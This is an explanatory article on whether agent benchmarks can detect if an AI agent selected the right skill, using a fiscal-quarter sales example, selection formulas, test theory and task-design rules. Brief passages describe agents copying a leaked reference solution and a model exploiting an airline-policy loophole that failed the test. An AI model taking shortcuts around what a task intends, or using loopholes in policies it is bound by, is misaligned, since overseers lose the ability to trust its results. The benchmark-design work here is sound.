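# Skill discriminability: whether a benchmark can tell agents that choose the right tool from those that do not

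## Agents, tools and skills, and what a benchmark score leaves out

Skill discriminability is how much a benchmark's results differ between AI agents that select the right skill for a task and agents that do not. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling a program and reading its output each time, until it finishes the task or runs out of time. The software around the model, called the harness, shows the model its options, runs the actions it selects and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common harnesses.

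A tool is a function or program that the agent can call, such as a web search or a database query. A skill is mostly text. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks for measuring how much skills help, defines a skill as a reusable package of files for a class of tasks. The package must include one file of plain-language instructions, and it can also include scripts, templates and worked examples. A skill has an effect only if the harness makes the instructions available to the model and the model acts on them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The comparison is roughly right, because most of a skill describes how a particular organization does things.

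When an attempt ends, a verifier checks whether it succeeded. In SkillsBench the verifier is a set of scripted tests; other benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, and it is the main result reported for most benchmarks. In *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, a survey of work on skills, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the measures in use are mostly pass-or-fail.

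### How a skill reaches the agent

Anthropic launched the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and other harness makers adopted it. An agent may now have a large library of skills installed, most of them irrelevant to the task, and their full text would crowd out everything else the model has to read. Harnesses therefore use progressive disclosure, which the standard's website, Agent Skills, divides into three stages. At startup, the harness loads only the name and description of each skill. If a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full instructions in a file named SKILL.md. It then follows them, opening any bundled files as it needs them.

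Anthropic's example is a skill for handling PDF files. The model starts with the user's message and a list of skill names and descriptions. It selects the PDF skill and opens its SKILL.md, which refers to a separate file about filling in forms. Because the task involves a form, the model reads that file too before starting work.

*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents use skills, formalizes the same arrangement. A skill is a pair (m, p), where m holds the name, short description and file path, and p is the full procedure. The agent starts with the user's request, a working environment and m, and sees p only if it retrieves it. It therefore has to choose from a few lines, which the standard caps at 1,024 characters, and anything the description omits cannot affect the choice. Tools usually involve one step fewer, because the agent calls a tool directly without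 opening further text, but it still chooses from a name and a description.

### A sales report for a year that starts in February

Suppose a firm's financial year starts on 1 February, so its first quarter runs from February to April. Two agents receive a table of monthly sales and a request to report sales by quarter. The firm's calendar is in one of their installed skills, but not in the request or the table. One agent opens that skill and groups the months as the firm does. The other doesn't open it and guesses that the firm uses ordinary calendar quarters, starting in January.

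The guess is an easy mistake to make. *Optimizing skill descriptions*, Agent Skills' guide for people who write skills, says that agents typically consult skills only for tasks beyond what they can handle alone. For a one-step request such as reading a PDF, they may not open a skill even if it matches perfectly. Adding up sales by quarter looks like such a request, and nothing in it shows that the agent lacks a fact.

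*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a similar real case. A skill for the Hugging Face model-sharing site gives agents the site's new command name, hf. Without the skill, the agent consistently used the old name, huggingface-cli. The evaluation detected the difference because its marking criteria covered the command. A verifier that checked only whether the right file had arrived would accept either name as long as both worked.

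In the sales task, the test data determine whether the benchmark can tell agents that choose the right tool from those that do not. In this example, the verifier compares four quarterly totals with the correct ones, and sales are 100 in every month except where the table below gives a peak.

| Monthly sales | Agent that opened the skill | Agent that guessed | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 300, 300, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 300, 300 | both |
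| Peak of 400 in December | 300, 300, 300, 600 | 300, 300, 300, 600 | both |
| Peak of 400 in July | 300, 600, 300, 300 | 300, 300, 600, 300 | only the agent that opened the skill |

The firm's first quarter leaves out January and includes April, so the two first-quarter totals agree whenever January and April sales are equal. The second-quarter totals agree when April equals July, the third when July equals October, and the fourth when October equals the following January. Both agents therefore produce identical reports exactly when all five of those months have the same sales. Flat data meet this condition. So do flat data with a Christmas peak, because December belongs to the fourth quarter under either calendar, and many people would add such a peak to make a retail table look realistic.

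This task discriminates between the two agents on the July data but not on the other data, even though the request, the skill and both agents' behaviour are the same in each case.

### From an installed skill to a passed task

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) published the design of their benchmark, *SkillBuffBench*, in November 2026, ahead of its results. They describe an agent with a skill library, which sees the descriptions of every installed skill and must recognise that one applies, choose it over plausible distractors (available skills that are wrong for the task), and follow it. Adding availability at the start and success at the end gives the full sequence: the skill is available, and the agent notices it, selects it, opens it, follows it, and succeeds.

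Any of these steps can fail. Whether a skill is available depends on the harness, which determines which folders it scans, how it presents the descriptions and how many of them fit. The agent may not notice a relevant skill if the description is poorly worded. For example, "finance conventions" may not bring quarterly sales to mind. An agent that does notice the skill may still choose a similar one, such as a skill for quarterly tax filings, which follow a different calendar. Opening the skill is the only step that is easy to observe, because the harness can log when the agent loads SKILL.md.

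The agent may then read the instructions and not carry them out. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the skills directly, so the agents did not have to find them. On the tasks selected for study, 86% of the weaker models' failed runs still broke a requirement stated in the skill. An agent that follows the calendar faithfully can also add up a column wrongly, or save the report in a location the verifier does not check.

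The pass rate measures only the final outcome. Dong and colleagues point out that when an agent with a library fails, it may never have selected the relevant skill, or it may have selected the skill and got no help from it. Those failures need different fixes but produce the same score. In *SkillRet*, a benchmark for skill search, Kang, Cho and Kim (2026) list other possible causes, including poor coordination of several skills and a mismatch with the context, so they test the search separately. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* that a change in pass rate does not show which instructions an agent followed or where it had difficulty.

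Passes are just as ambiguous, and this matters more here. The guessing agent with the December data failed at an early step in the chain and still passed. A model may also know the procedure from its training or work it out from files in the environment. Because an agent can pass without completing the earlier steps, a high pass rate on tasks that come with skills is weak evidence that the agent chose any of them well.

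### Names for the idea

The phrase "skill discriminability" has no settled meaning. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using it, listing "High Skill-discriminability" among three design principles for a benchmark of 30 tasks. The principle is that an agent with the right skill should produce good work, while one without it should fail or do far worse. To this end, experts first picked skills from public collections and then wrote tasks around them. This makes the skill likely to be relevant to the task, but only a run without the skill can show whether a strong model needs it.

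To assess what they call "benchmark discriminability", Kang and colleagues ask reviewers whether a model without the skill would fail to answer each test query. A language model judges the queries first, and human experts then check them. These judgments are predictions, which are practical to make for thousands of queries but depend on how well the reviewers understand current models.

Other definitions are based on actual runs. Reviewers for SkillsBench reject tasks with "no measurable separation" between attempts with and without skills. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "skill-dependent" if a fixed agent without the skill passes each version of the task in at most half of ten runs, and the same or a stronger model succeeds at least once with a skill written by a person. These conditions are looser than the name suggests, because a version that the agent solves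 five times in ten without the skill, and only once in several tries with it, would qualify.

Yang and colleagues define a model's skill gain as its score on a task with a skill minus its score without it. In the main case, they call a pair of task and skill "skill-sensitive" if the strongest models gain at least 10 points on average and at least 10 points more than the weakest models. Of 607 pairs, 103 qualified. The second requirement suits their aim of finding out why weak models get so little from skills, but it gives "skill-sensitive" an unusual meaning, because a pair would not qualify if the skill raised every model's score by 30 points.

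"Utility" is the most common word. Cheng and colleagues define the "downstream utility" of a skill as the difference in pass rate between having the skill and having none, on the same tasks with the same model and harness. *Skill-Venus* (2026), which builds tasks for training and testing skill search, keeps a task if at least one paired comparison shows a benefit from the skill. That is a low bar, and some tasks may pass it by chance.

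All these run-based measures compare how agents perform with and without a skill. That comparison is relevant to discriminability, since a task that agents pass equally well without the skill cannot show which of them selected it, but it does not establish discriminability. Suppose the firm's library also holds a payroll skill that happens to mention the February calendar. An agent that opens the payroll skill by mistake still reports the right totals, and the task counts as skill-dependent even though it does not detect the wrong choice. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing selection. It measures a skill's benefit once when the skill is alone in the workspace and once when it is among decoys, and calls the change between the two the "routing premium".

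Skill discriminability is different from "discrimination" in test theory, the statistics behind school examinations. There, a question's discrimination is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the ability of the person answering. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, estimates this quantity for its tasks. A task can have very high discrimination because good programmers pass it and poor ones fail, even if it offers no skills to choose from.

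### Decisions that depend on it

The most immediate decision is whether to install or keep a skill. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, which announces testing features for skill writers, recommends running the tests without the skill, which may no longer be necessary if the model now passes. *Beyond Gain* (2026), on when to retire a skill, likewise considers whether the capability remains after the skill is removed. This reasoning is sound only if passing the tests requires the knowledge the skill contains. A firm that tests its calendar skill on the December data will see every run pass, even without the skill. If it then uninstalls the skill, it will book its next July promotion to the wrong quarter. Anthropic expects skills that make up for a model's weaknesses to become less necessary as models improve, and skills that record a team's own way of working to last longer. The calendar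 skill is closer to the second kind, because a model can't work out from general ability alone when a particular firm's year begins.

Choosing an agent is harder still with an undiscriminating benchmark. Two agents may have the same pass rate even though one relies on general competence and rarely opens a skill, while the other reads the house rules. The second agent suits a firm with many house rules better, but the benchmark scores them equally. Opening the right skill and following it are also separate abilities in practice. Han and colleagues found models that opened the relevant skill in only about a third of tasks but, once they had opened it, followed it about as well as models with twice their overall score. A firm also has to choose a harness, the software that presents skills to the model, because the same model can notice and open different skills in different harnesses.

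Dong and colleagues treat an agent's score with a skill picked by a person as an upper bound on how well it could do if it chose well. They count how much lower the score is with the full library as the loss from having to find the skill. A large loss is a reason to work on descriptions and search, while a small gain over no skill, even with the picked skill, suggests a problem with the skill's content or the agent's ability to follow it. The library may contain a better skill than the one the person picked, so an agent could exceed the bound. On tasks like the flat-sales version, an agent that can add passes with no skill, with the picked skill and with the full library. Its measured loss is then zero, the same as for an agent that always finds the right skill.

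## Stating what the score should tell apart

A pass rate on a skill benchmark can be used to support four different claims: that the skill helps, that the agent finds it, that the agent follows it, or that the whole system works. Each claim needs a different comparison, so benchmark designers have to choose a claim before they write any tasks. The comparisons run the same task under three conditions. The agent gets no skill in the no-skill condition, gets the right skill in the supplied-skill condition, and has to choose among many skills in the library condition.

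| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The skill helps | Pass rate with the skill supplied, against pass rate with no skill |
| The agent finds the skill | The skills it opened in the library condition, against the right skill for each task |
| The agent follows the skill | What it did after opening the skill, against the skill's instructions |
| The whole system works | Pass rate in the library condition, against the level the user needs or a rival system |

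Dong and colleagues use all three conditions, with the same prompt each time, which never names a skill. They subtract the no-skill result from each of the others to get a curated gain and an automatic gain. Suppose an agent passes 40% of tasks with no skill, 70% with the right skill supplied and 55% with the library. The curated gain is 30 points and the automatic gain is 15, so half the benefit is lost when the agent has to find the skill itself. The 30-point gain is good evidence that the skill helps, but it doesn't measure how much a user will benefit when the agent has to find it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found this kind of loss, with performance dropping substantially across settings in which the right skills were always available to the agent.

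A claim that a skill helps also has to name the agent and the tasks. Yang and colleagues found only a small average gain from skills across their 607 tasks. On the 103 skill-sensitive pairs, strong and mid-range models gained up to 31.1 points, while weak models barely changed and the weakest got worse. Some of that contrast comes from how they picked the pairs. Still, skills helped some models but not others on the same tasks.

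### What a wrong choice costs

Take one task with one right skill, and sort an agent's attempts into two groups. In a share s of them the agent selects the right skill, and it passes those at a rate p_right. In the remaining 1 − s it uses another skill or none, and passes at a rate p_wrong. Adding the passes from both groups gives

pass rate = s × p_right + (1 − s) × p_wrong

which is the same as p_wrong + s × (p_right − p_wrong). The difference in the brackets is the cost of a wrong choice. If agents A and B are alike in everything except selection, they share p_right and p_wrong, and subtracting one pass rate from the other leaves

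difference = (s_A − s_B) × (p_right − p_wrong)

So the benchmark multiplies the difference in how often agents choose the right tool by how much a wrong choice lowers the pass rate. For example, agent A might choose correctly 90% of the time and agent B 50%, with both passing 80% of attempts after a right choice.

| Pass rate after a wrong choice | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
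| 75% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 2 points |
| 20% | 74% | 50% | 24 points |

In the second row, the agents choose exactly as they did before, and only the task has changed. It would take a great many runs to tell a gap of 2 points from chance. On the flat version of the sales data, both calendars produce the same report, so choosing the wrong one loses no points and no number of runs would help.

Real benchmarks differ this much. In *SkillCoach*, which presents a method for grading how agents use skills, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured five strong agents with and without the right skill. With the skill, the average pass rate rose from 33.8% to 47.2% on the SkillsBench tasks, and from 16.8% to 67.6% on a set of test tasks that the researchers had selected for depending on skills. If the no-skill rate stands in for p_wrong, agents A and B would be about 5 points apart on the first set and 20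 on the second.

The stand-in is rough because p_wrong also covers attempts with a distractor. A distractor can be worse than no skill if it leads the agent through the wrong procedure, or better if it contains something useful, like the payroll skill that happens to mention the firm's calendar.

### Equal scores from unequal agents

Even when a wrong choice greatly lowers the chance of passing, the score doesn't measure selection alone. Suppose a wrong choice always fails, so p_wrong is zero. One agent selects the right skill 90% of the time and passes 60% of those attempts. Another selects it 60% of the time and passes 90% of those. The first is better at selecting skills and the second is better at using them, but both score 54% because the pass rate is the product of the two rates.

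Han and colleagues report a real case that goes further than a tie, in which reading a combined score as a measure of selection would rank two models in the wrong order. Their score gives an agent no credit for a run unless the agent opened the relevant skill, which sets p_wrong to zero by rule. In the Codex harness, GPT-5.5 opened the skill in 96.6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 83.6%. Yet Opus had the higher combined score, 0.535 against 0.503, because it followed the skill's instructions more faithfully after opening it.

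When both agents in the 54% example are given the right skill, the first passes 60% of attempts and the second 90%. Having to choose therefore lowers the first agent's pass rate by 6 points and the second's by 36. If an agent does as well with a skill it is given as with one it found, this loss equals (1 − s) × (p_right − p_wrong). The loss is small when the agent usually chooses the right skill or when the right skill works only slightly better than a wrong one.

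One can also solve the formula for s, but the estimate is unreliable when p_right and p_wrong are close. With p_right at 80% and p_wrong at 75%, a one-point error in the library pass rate moves the estimate of s by 20 points. Checking which skills the agent opened is more direct.

### Where the formula stops holding

The formula is exact for one agent on one task, since it only adds up two groups of attempts. It becomes an approximation when someone compares agents or averages over many tasks.

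Real agents rarely differ only in selection, and those that select well may also execute better. Suppose agent A selects correctly 90% of the time, passing 90% of attempts after a right choice and 30% after a wrong one. Agent B selects correctly 50% of the time and passes 70% and 10%, respectively. They score 84% and 40%. A wrong choice lowers the pass rate by 60 points for both, so selection accounts for 0.4 × 60 = 24 of the 44 points between them. The other 20 points come from A's better execution, whichever skill it opens, so attributing the whole gap to selection would nearly double its estimated effect.

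It is unclear whether the two abilities go together in practice. Han and colleagues tested eight models. In Claude Code, the four that opened the skill most often had an average score of 0.615 for following it, compared with 0.598 for the other four. In Codex the averages were 0.560 and 0.501, and one model, Qwen3.6-Max, accounted for the gap. This looks like weak evidence that the two abilities are weakly linked. The score for following also covers only runs in which the model opened the skill, so a model that opens it in a third of its runs may be scored on the tasks where the skill is easiest to recognise and carry out.

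The same problem appears when an author averages over tasks, because the right skill can also be harder to choose on hard tasks. Imagine an agent that makes ten attempts at each of two tasks and fails whenever it chooses wrongly. On the easy task it opens the right skill every time and passes every time. On the hard task it opens the right skill twice and passes once. It passes 11 of the 12 attempts where it chose correctly, or 92%. That rate overestimates how often the agent would pass if it always chose correctly. It would then pass all ten easy attempts and about half of the hard ones, or about 75% overall.

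The bias can also run the other way. Agents often skip skills on tasks they expect to manage alone. If they judge this correctly, their attempts without a skill will mostly be at easy tasks. Then p_wrong looks high and choosing wrongly seems to do little harm, even if it would greatly reduce success on the tasks where the agents did consult a skill.

Finally, the formula treats selection as a yes-or-no event, but an agent may open a distractor, see that it does not fit and then open the right skill, or it may find only one of the two skills a task needs. Zhu and colleagues give partial credit based on how much the opened skills overlap with the right ones. Benchmark designers need to choose a rule before the runs, because different rules give different values of s from the same log. Two agents with the same s can also make different mistakes. If one opens nothing when it goes wrong and the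 other opens the payroll skill, they have different values of p_wrong and will score differently on the sales task.

### Separating strong models from weak ones

The simplest measure of a single question's, or item's, discrimination in the test-theory sense is the difference between strong and weak models' pass rates on it. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a paper on shortening benchmarks, ranks the models by overall score and subtracts the pass rate of the bottom 27% from that of the top 27%. With 20 models, each group has five. If all five strong models and one weak model pass an item, its discrimination is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

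Item response theory gets at the same property by fitting a curve. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Compare a model one unit above that point with a model one unit below it. When a is 1 they pass 73% and 27% of the time, and when a is 3 they pass 95% and 5%. The estimate can misbehave with few models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that if an item happens to divide the observed models perfectly, a never settles on a value, because a steeper curve always fits better.

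On the sales task, discrimination in this sense can be higher for the version that does not need the skill. With the flat data, if the five strongest models add up columns reliably and four of the five weakest do not, discrimination is 0.8, although opening the calendar skill makes no difference. The July data do require the skill. If three models in each group open it and only those models pass, both groups pass at 60% and discrimination is zero, although passing depends entirely on whether the model opens the skill. Discrimination could be negative if the strong models were confident enough to skip the skill and the weak ones opened it.

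The confusion can be harmful when authors shorten a benchmark to save money. An item's statistical information rises with the square of its discrimination, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses that information to pick items for shorter tests. The method suits a test of overall ability, but on a skill benchmark it would tend to keep the flat-data task and drop the July task.

More elaborate statistical models can at least detect that something other than overall ability affects scores. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places language models and items in a shared space, where a model is more likely to pass the items near it than its overall ability and the items' difficulty would predict. A group of agents might sit close to a group of tasks that need a skill. Someone would still have to find out whether those tasks have skill selection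 in common or something else, such as the use of spreadsheets.

### Construct validity and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same underlying problem when testing qualities, such as anxiety, that no single observation defines. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a quality a construct and put the investigator's question as "What constructs account for variance in test performance?" A test has construct validity to the degree that the intended construct accounts for the differences in scores. High agreement among a test's own items does not establish this, and Cronbach and Meehl advised against listing measures of that agreement under "validity" in test manuals.

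Most readers of a benchmark want to know whether an agent can choose well in general, with libraries and tasks the benchmark does not contain. That general ability is a construct, whereas the skill an agent opened in a given run is a recorded fact. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that gaps in construct validity are common and offers a checklist for benchmark authors.

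Much of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl recommended carries over to skills. They suggested comparing groups that ought to differ, so agents known to choose well should outscore agents known to choose badly. They valued experiments that change the quality being measured and check whether the score changes. Here, this could mean rewriting a skill's description so that the agent stops noticing it. They also suggested watching people take the test, which in one case showed that a Navy aptitude test involved two separate abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Reading an agent's run record serves the same purpose, and might show that most failures on a test meant to measure tool selection are arithmetic errors.

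Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, applies their theory to language models. A nomological network is a set of stated relations between a construct, other constructs and things one can observe. Freiesleben wants authors to write it down before they build the benchmark. For skill selection, a small network might predict that scores fall when the library gains similar-looking skills, rise when descriptions become clearer, and stay the same when the arithmetic gets harder but the agent can still do it. If a prediction fails, either the benchmark or the theory may be at fault, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

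A stricter rival account, which Freiesleben attributes to the psychologist Denny Borsboom, holds that a test is valid only if the quality it is meant to measure exists and differences in that quality cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too strict for reasoning, since nobody can yet identify reasoning inside a model and vary it. Selection is an easier case because an experimenter can give the agent the wrong skill and measure how much the score changes. The causal test can therefore be applied to individual choices, even if not to the general ability behind them.

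Discriminant validity requires that a test not agree too closely with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave as the classic failure a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but its sense-of-humour part correlated at 0.48 with a comprehension test from a separate battery for mental alertness. These correlations were no evidence that the test measured a distinct social ability.

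Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every score reflects both the quality being measured and the method of measuring it. To separate the two, an investigator measures several qualities by several methods and compares all the correlations. A skill benchmark could measure both selection and following twice, once from the run record and once from differences in pass rate between conditions. The two measures of selection should correlate more strongly with each other than selection does with following, even when selection and following are both measured from the run record.

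Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. A knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark often ranked the models as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did. Sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

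Researchers designed over-refusal tests to catch models that were too cautious, which refusal tests could not detect. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. The analogous step for skills is to include tasks where the agent should not open any, so that an agent that opens every skill it sees cannot look like a good selector.

Correlations across models are hard to interpret because larger models tend to be better at everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the abilities researchers extract from tables of benchmark scores are often stand-ins for model size. Desai and colleagues say that their analysis of discrimination does not account for a dominant general ability. A selection benchmark may therefore be good even if it correlates highly with a coding benchmark, and a low correlation alone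 would not prove it good, since noise also lowers correlations. Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the skill are better evidence.

### The case for scoring only the finished work

A buyer may see no reason to measure tool selection, a position Cronbach and Meehl allowed for. They observed that an employer cares about a block-sorting test only for what it predicts, and that when a test is a sample of the work itself, performance on it may be all that matters. A firm that wants correct sales reports can test an agent on a fair sample of its own reports and count how many are correct, and for that purpose the two agents that scored 54% are equal.

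Grading the steps an agent takes can also penalise good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written but got the customer a better result than the test's designers had thought of. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks, because the model may take an unexpected path that is entirely correct. Most coding benchmarks already grade the result instead. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, accepts any fix that makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

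Suppose that in the firm's ordinary work an agent passes 75% of the time after choosing the wrong tool and 80% after choosing the right one. By the formula, replacing an agent that chooses correctly 50% of the time with one that does so 90% of the time is then worth 2 points to the firm. A benchmark built from tasks selected for a 20% pass rate after a wrong choice, and the same 80% after a right one, would show a gain of 24 points. Tasks that discriminate well on skill are unrepresentative by design, so they are useful for comparing how agents choose but a poor guide to how many of the firm's reports will be right next month.

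I think the buyer's argument holds for as long as the work and the library stay as they were in the trial.

Suppose the firm rewrites its skill descriptions and both of the tied agents now select correctly 95% of the time. The careless agent's pass rate rises from 54% to 57%, and the careful agent's rises from 54% to 85.5%. The firm could not have known from the original pass rates which agent would gain more from the rewrite, or that the descriptions needed fixing.

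A check of the finished work can also be too narrow, even for a buyer who cares only about results. An agent can produce a perfect report after doing something to the database that it should not have done, and Han and colleagues score separately whether an agent avoided operations that the skill forbids. It is also easy to leave out time and money. Anthropic built tests of tool choice for its browser agent, which can either extract a page's text or take screenshots. Extracting text is faster but gives the agent more to read. Anthropic credits those tests with making the agent faster and more accurate. A buyer could measure much of this by adding running time, cost and side effects to the definition of success, without checking which skill the agent opened.

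Developers who maintain a skill library do need to know whether an agent chose the right skill. Zhu and colleagues grade skill selection separately from the verifier's result. An agent that uses the wrong skill and reaches the right answer by trial and error still passes, but the developer can see that the library did not help.

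## Writing tasks that depend on the right skill

An agent that chooses the wrong skill loses points only if the task requires something it can't supply without the right one. Han and colleagues build their tasks around skill-exclusive requirements, which come from the skill and can't be inferred from the request or ordinary good practice. "Our year starts on 1 February" is one example, whereas "Check that the quarters add up to the annual total" doesn't qualify because a capable model would probably do that unprompted. Their tasks contain an average of 4.8 skill-exclusive requirements.

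### Where the dependence comes from

This problem existed before skills did. In *ToolQA*, Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted to test whether language models could answer questions by using tools, but models had already memorised many of the answers. They therefore looked for reference data that models had not trained on, with facts that reasoning alone could not supply. Their sources included a diary of invented people and events, which ChatGPT wrote, and a table of about four million recent flights.

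ChatGPT also drafted question templates, and the researchers kept those that a model could answer from the data but not from memory. One program filled in the blanks, and a second worked out the answers from the table. One question, for example, might ask whether a particular flight from Los Angeles to Chicago had been cancelled or diverted. This produced 1,530 questions. Without tools, ChatGPT correctly answered 5.6% of the easy ones and 2.0% of the hard ones. The best scores with tools were 43.1% and 8.2%.

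ChatGPT got none of the easy diary questions right and 1% of the hard ones, but it solved 26% of the school arithmetic problems, which the researchers had picked because ChatGPT got them wrong. Tools barely helped on the arithmetic problems, where the systems that used them scored between 23% and 32%. A question that a model happens to fail is weaker evidence that tools are needed than a question about a fact it has never seen, and better models will answer the first kind without tools.

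Recent facts also lose their value, because later models may train on them. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) still includes 1,430 ToolQA tasks, each run with and without a skill. Anyone reusing old questions needs to run them again without the tool or skill, because the 2023 result applies only to 2023 models.

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from documents they are given. Experts invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material, such as a mathematical definition, or used very new or specialised material. One task supplies the documentation for a drone-delivery system and asks the model to turn plain requests into that system's commands. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. The tasks therefore depend strongly on the documents, but each set of documents and its tasks took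 about 20 hours of expert work.

It also isn't sufficient. The ten models that Dou and colleagues tested solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average, even with the documents. If agents on a skill benchmark passed at that rate after choosing the right skill, choosing the wrong one could lower the pass rate by at most 17.2 points. Task writers need a requirement that agents can usually meet with the skill but can't meet without it.

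House rules that contradict common practice often satisfy both conditions. Han and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many requests a web service accepts. A strong model knows that such limits exist, so a task that only checks for one doesn't show whether the agent used the skill. Their skill sets the limit per user, at a stated threshold, whereas a model might otherwise have set it per IP address. This rule is easy to follow but hard to guess without reading it.

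| Source of dependence | Example | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Private fact | The firm's year starts in February | A file in the folder mentions it |
| Value behind a tool | One flight in a table of four million | Later models train on the table |
| Unfamiliar interface | Commands for a new drone-delivery system | The agent can read the system's code |
| House rule against the usual default | A request limit for each user | The request hints at the rule |

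### The masked-skill check

Authors can test for dependence before they pay for a large run. Han and colleagues use a masked-skill check, which works as follows.

1. A language model lists every constraint in the skill.
2. The reviewers hide the skill and ask what a strong model would do by default, given only the request and its general knowledge.
3. They drop every constraint that the default behaviour already meets. The rest are skill-exclusive.
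4. Once a task exists, they repeat the check for each requirement that the task tests.

Suppose the calendar skill tells the agent to start the year in February, list the quarters in order and check the annual total. A model without the skill would start in January but would probably do the other two anyway, so only the first instruction helps show whether an agent used the skill. If the task gave one mark for each instruction, an agent that never opened the skill would probably still earn two of the three.

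The reviewers in this process are mostly language models. During skill selection, one model proposes constraints, and a reviewer model from a different company tries to refute each one while playing an engineer who has never read the skill. To be accepted, a skill needs at least one skill-exclusive constraint and at least one that a program can verify. For each finished task, at least two reviewers from different model families must agree that the requirement is hard to meet without the skill. If any reviewer finds a credible way to meet it without the skill, the authors reduce its weight or rebuild the task.

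The check concerns behaviour, but many verifiers examine only the final output. The sales task with flat data passes the check because a model without the skill would group the months wrongly. However, the totals come out the same, so the verifier can't detect the error. Han and colleagues partly avoid this problem by grading the run record as well as the files. An author whose verifier examines only the files also has to ask whether the default behaviour would change anything in them.

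A reviewer's answer is also only a prediction. In *Beyond Gain*, a language model read each skill and its marking items and kept the items that seemed to need the skill. One kept item required a TypeScript program to avoid the catch-all type "any". The skill stated that rule, but the tested model always followed it without the skill because avoiding "any" is routine. On 10% of 6,802 kept items, all four tested models passed every run without the skill. A few runs without the skill by the strongest available agent would catch most items like these, and would cost little compared with a full evaluation.

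### Clues in the request and the files

A requirement doesn't test whether the agent chose the right skill if the agent can find that requirement elsewhere. Han and colleagues reject requests that repeat the marking criteria as a checklist or hint at the intended fix. They also keep the skill's prescribed formats, tool names and settings out of the request. "Report sales by quarter, and remember that our year doesn't start in January" would be rejected because it hints at the fix, even though a manager might well write it.

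Input files can reveal the answer just as easily. In an early version of their benchmark, the input files included a reference solution, and models copied its behaviour without reading the skill. The sales task would have the same fault if its folder held last year's report with a column headed "Q1 (Feb–Apr)".

These slips are common when a language model writes the tasks. For one experiment in *Beyond Gain*, a model wrote a test task for each of 200 skills and was told to state the goal but not what the skill teaches. Of the 182 tasks that could be scored, 90 gave away the answer to at least one marking item. The main analysis used only the other 92.

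### When the skill contains the answer

The opposite fault is to write a skill that solves the particular task. Li and colleagues call such a skill "a hidden answer key". An agent that opens it will pass by copying the answer, and one that doesn't will fail. The task therefore appears to depend heavily on the skill, but the result is weak evidence of how the agent would use a skill on new work.

SkillsBench's leakage rule requires a skill to give guidance for a class of problems and never the solution to one instance. A skill must not contain task-specific file names, paths, identifiers or constants, the exact commands that solve the task, references to its tests, or the expected output. Contributors write the skills independently of the benchmark, and the task instructions never name the skills.

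Every submission has to pass four automated gates before a person reviews it:

| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Structure | The required files are present and correctly laid out |
| Reference solution | A worked solution passes every test |
| Origin of the instructions | A person wrote them, according to an AI-text detector and a human label |
| Leakage | The skill contains none of the banned material |

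In the last gate, an AI agent searches for the banned material. A maintainer then spends at least 30 minutes on each surviving submission, looking among other things for shortcuts such as reading the answer from a test file. SkillsBench kept 87 tasks from 400 submissions. The reference-solution gate also helps discriminability, because choosing the right skill can't help an agent with an impossible task. Dong and colleagues adopted the rule that a skill must serve a class of problems, and they hide reference solutions, expected values and verifier code from the agent.

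The ban on constants allows the date in the calendar skill because that date applies to every quarterly report the firm produces. It rules out a figure such as a second-quarter total of 600, which applies to only one table. A practical test is to change the sales figures and see whether the skill still works.

Zhong and colleagues build this test into their benchmark. Its 20 tasks come in 100 versions, with different data, numbers or wording, and one set of skills must work for every version of a task. A copied answer would fail on the second version, but the test can miss details that all the versions share. On a task about counting objects in video, one machine-written skill fixed the image-matching threshold at 0.9 and listed the paths of three image files. Li and colleagues' rule would forbid those paths. Skills produced by the same method passed 53% of the time on that task, compared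 with 40% for human-written skills.

### The sales task in three versions

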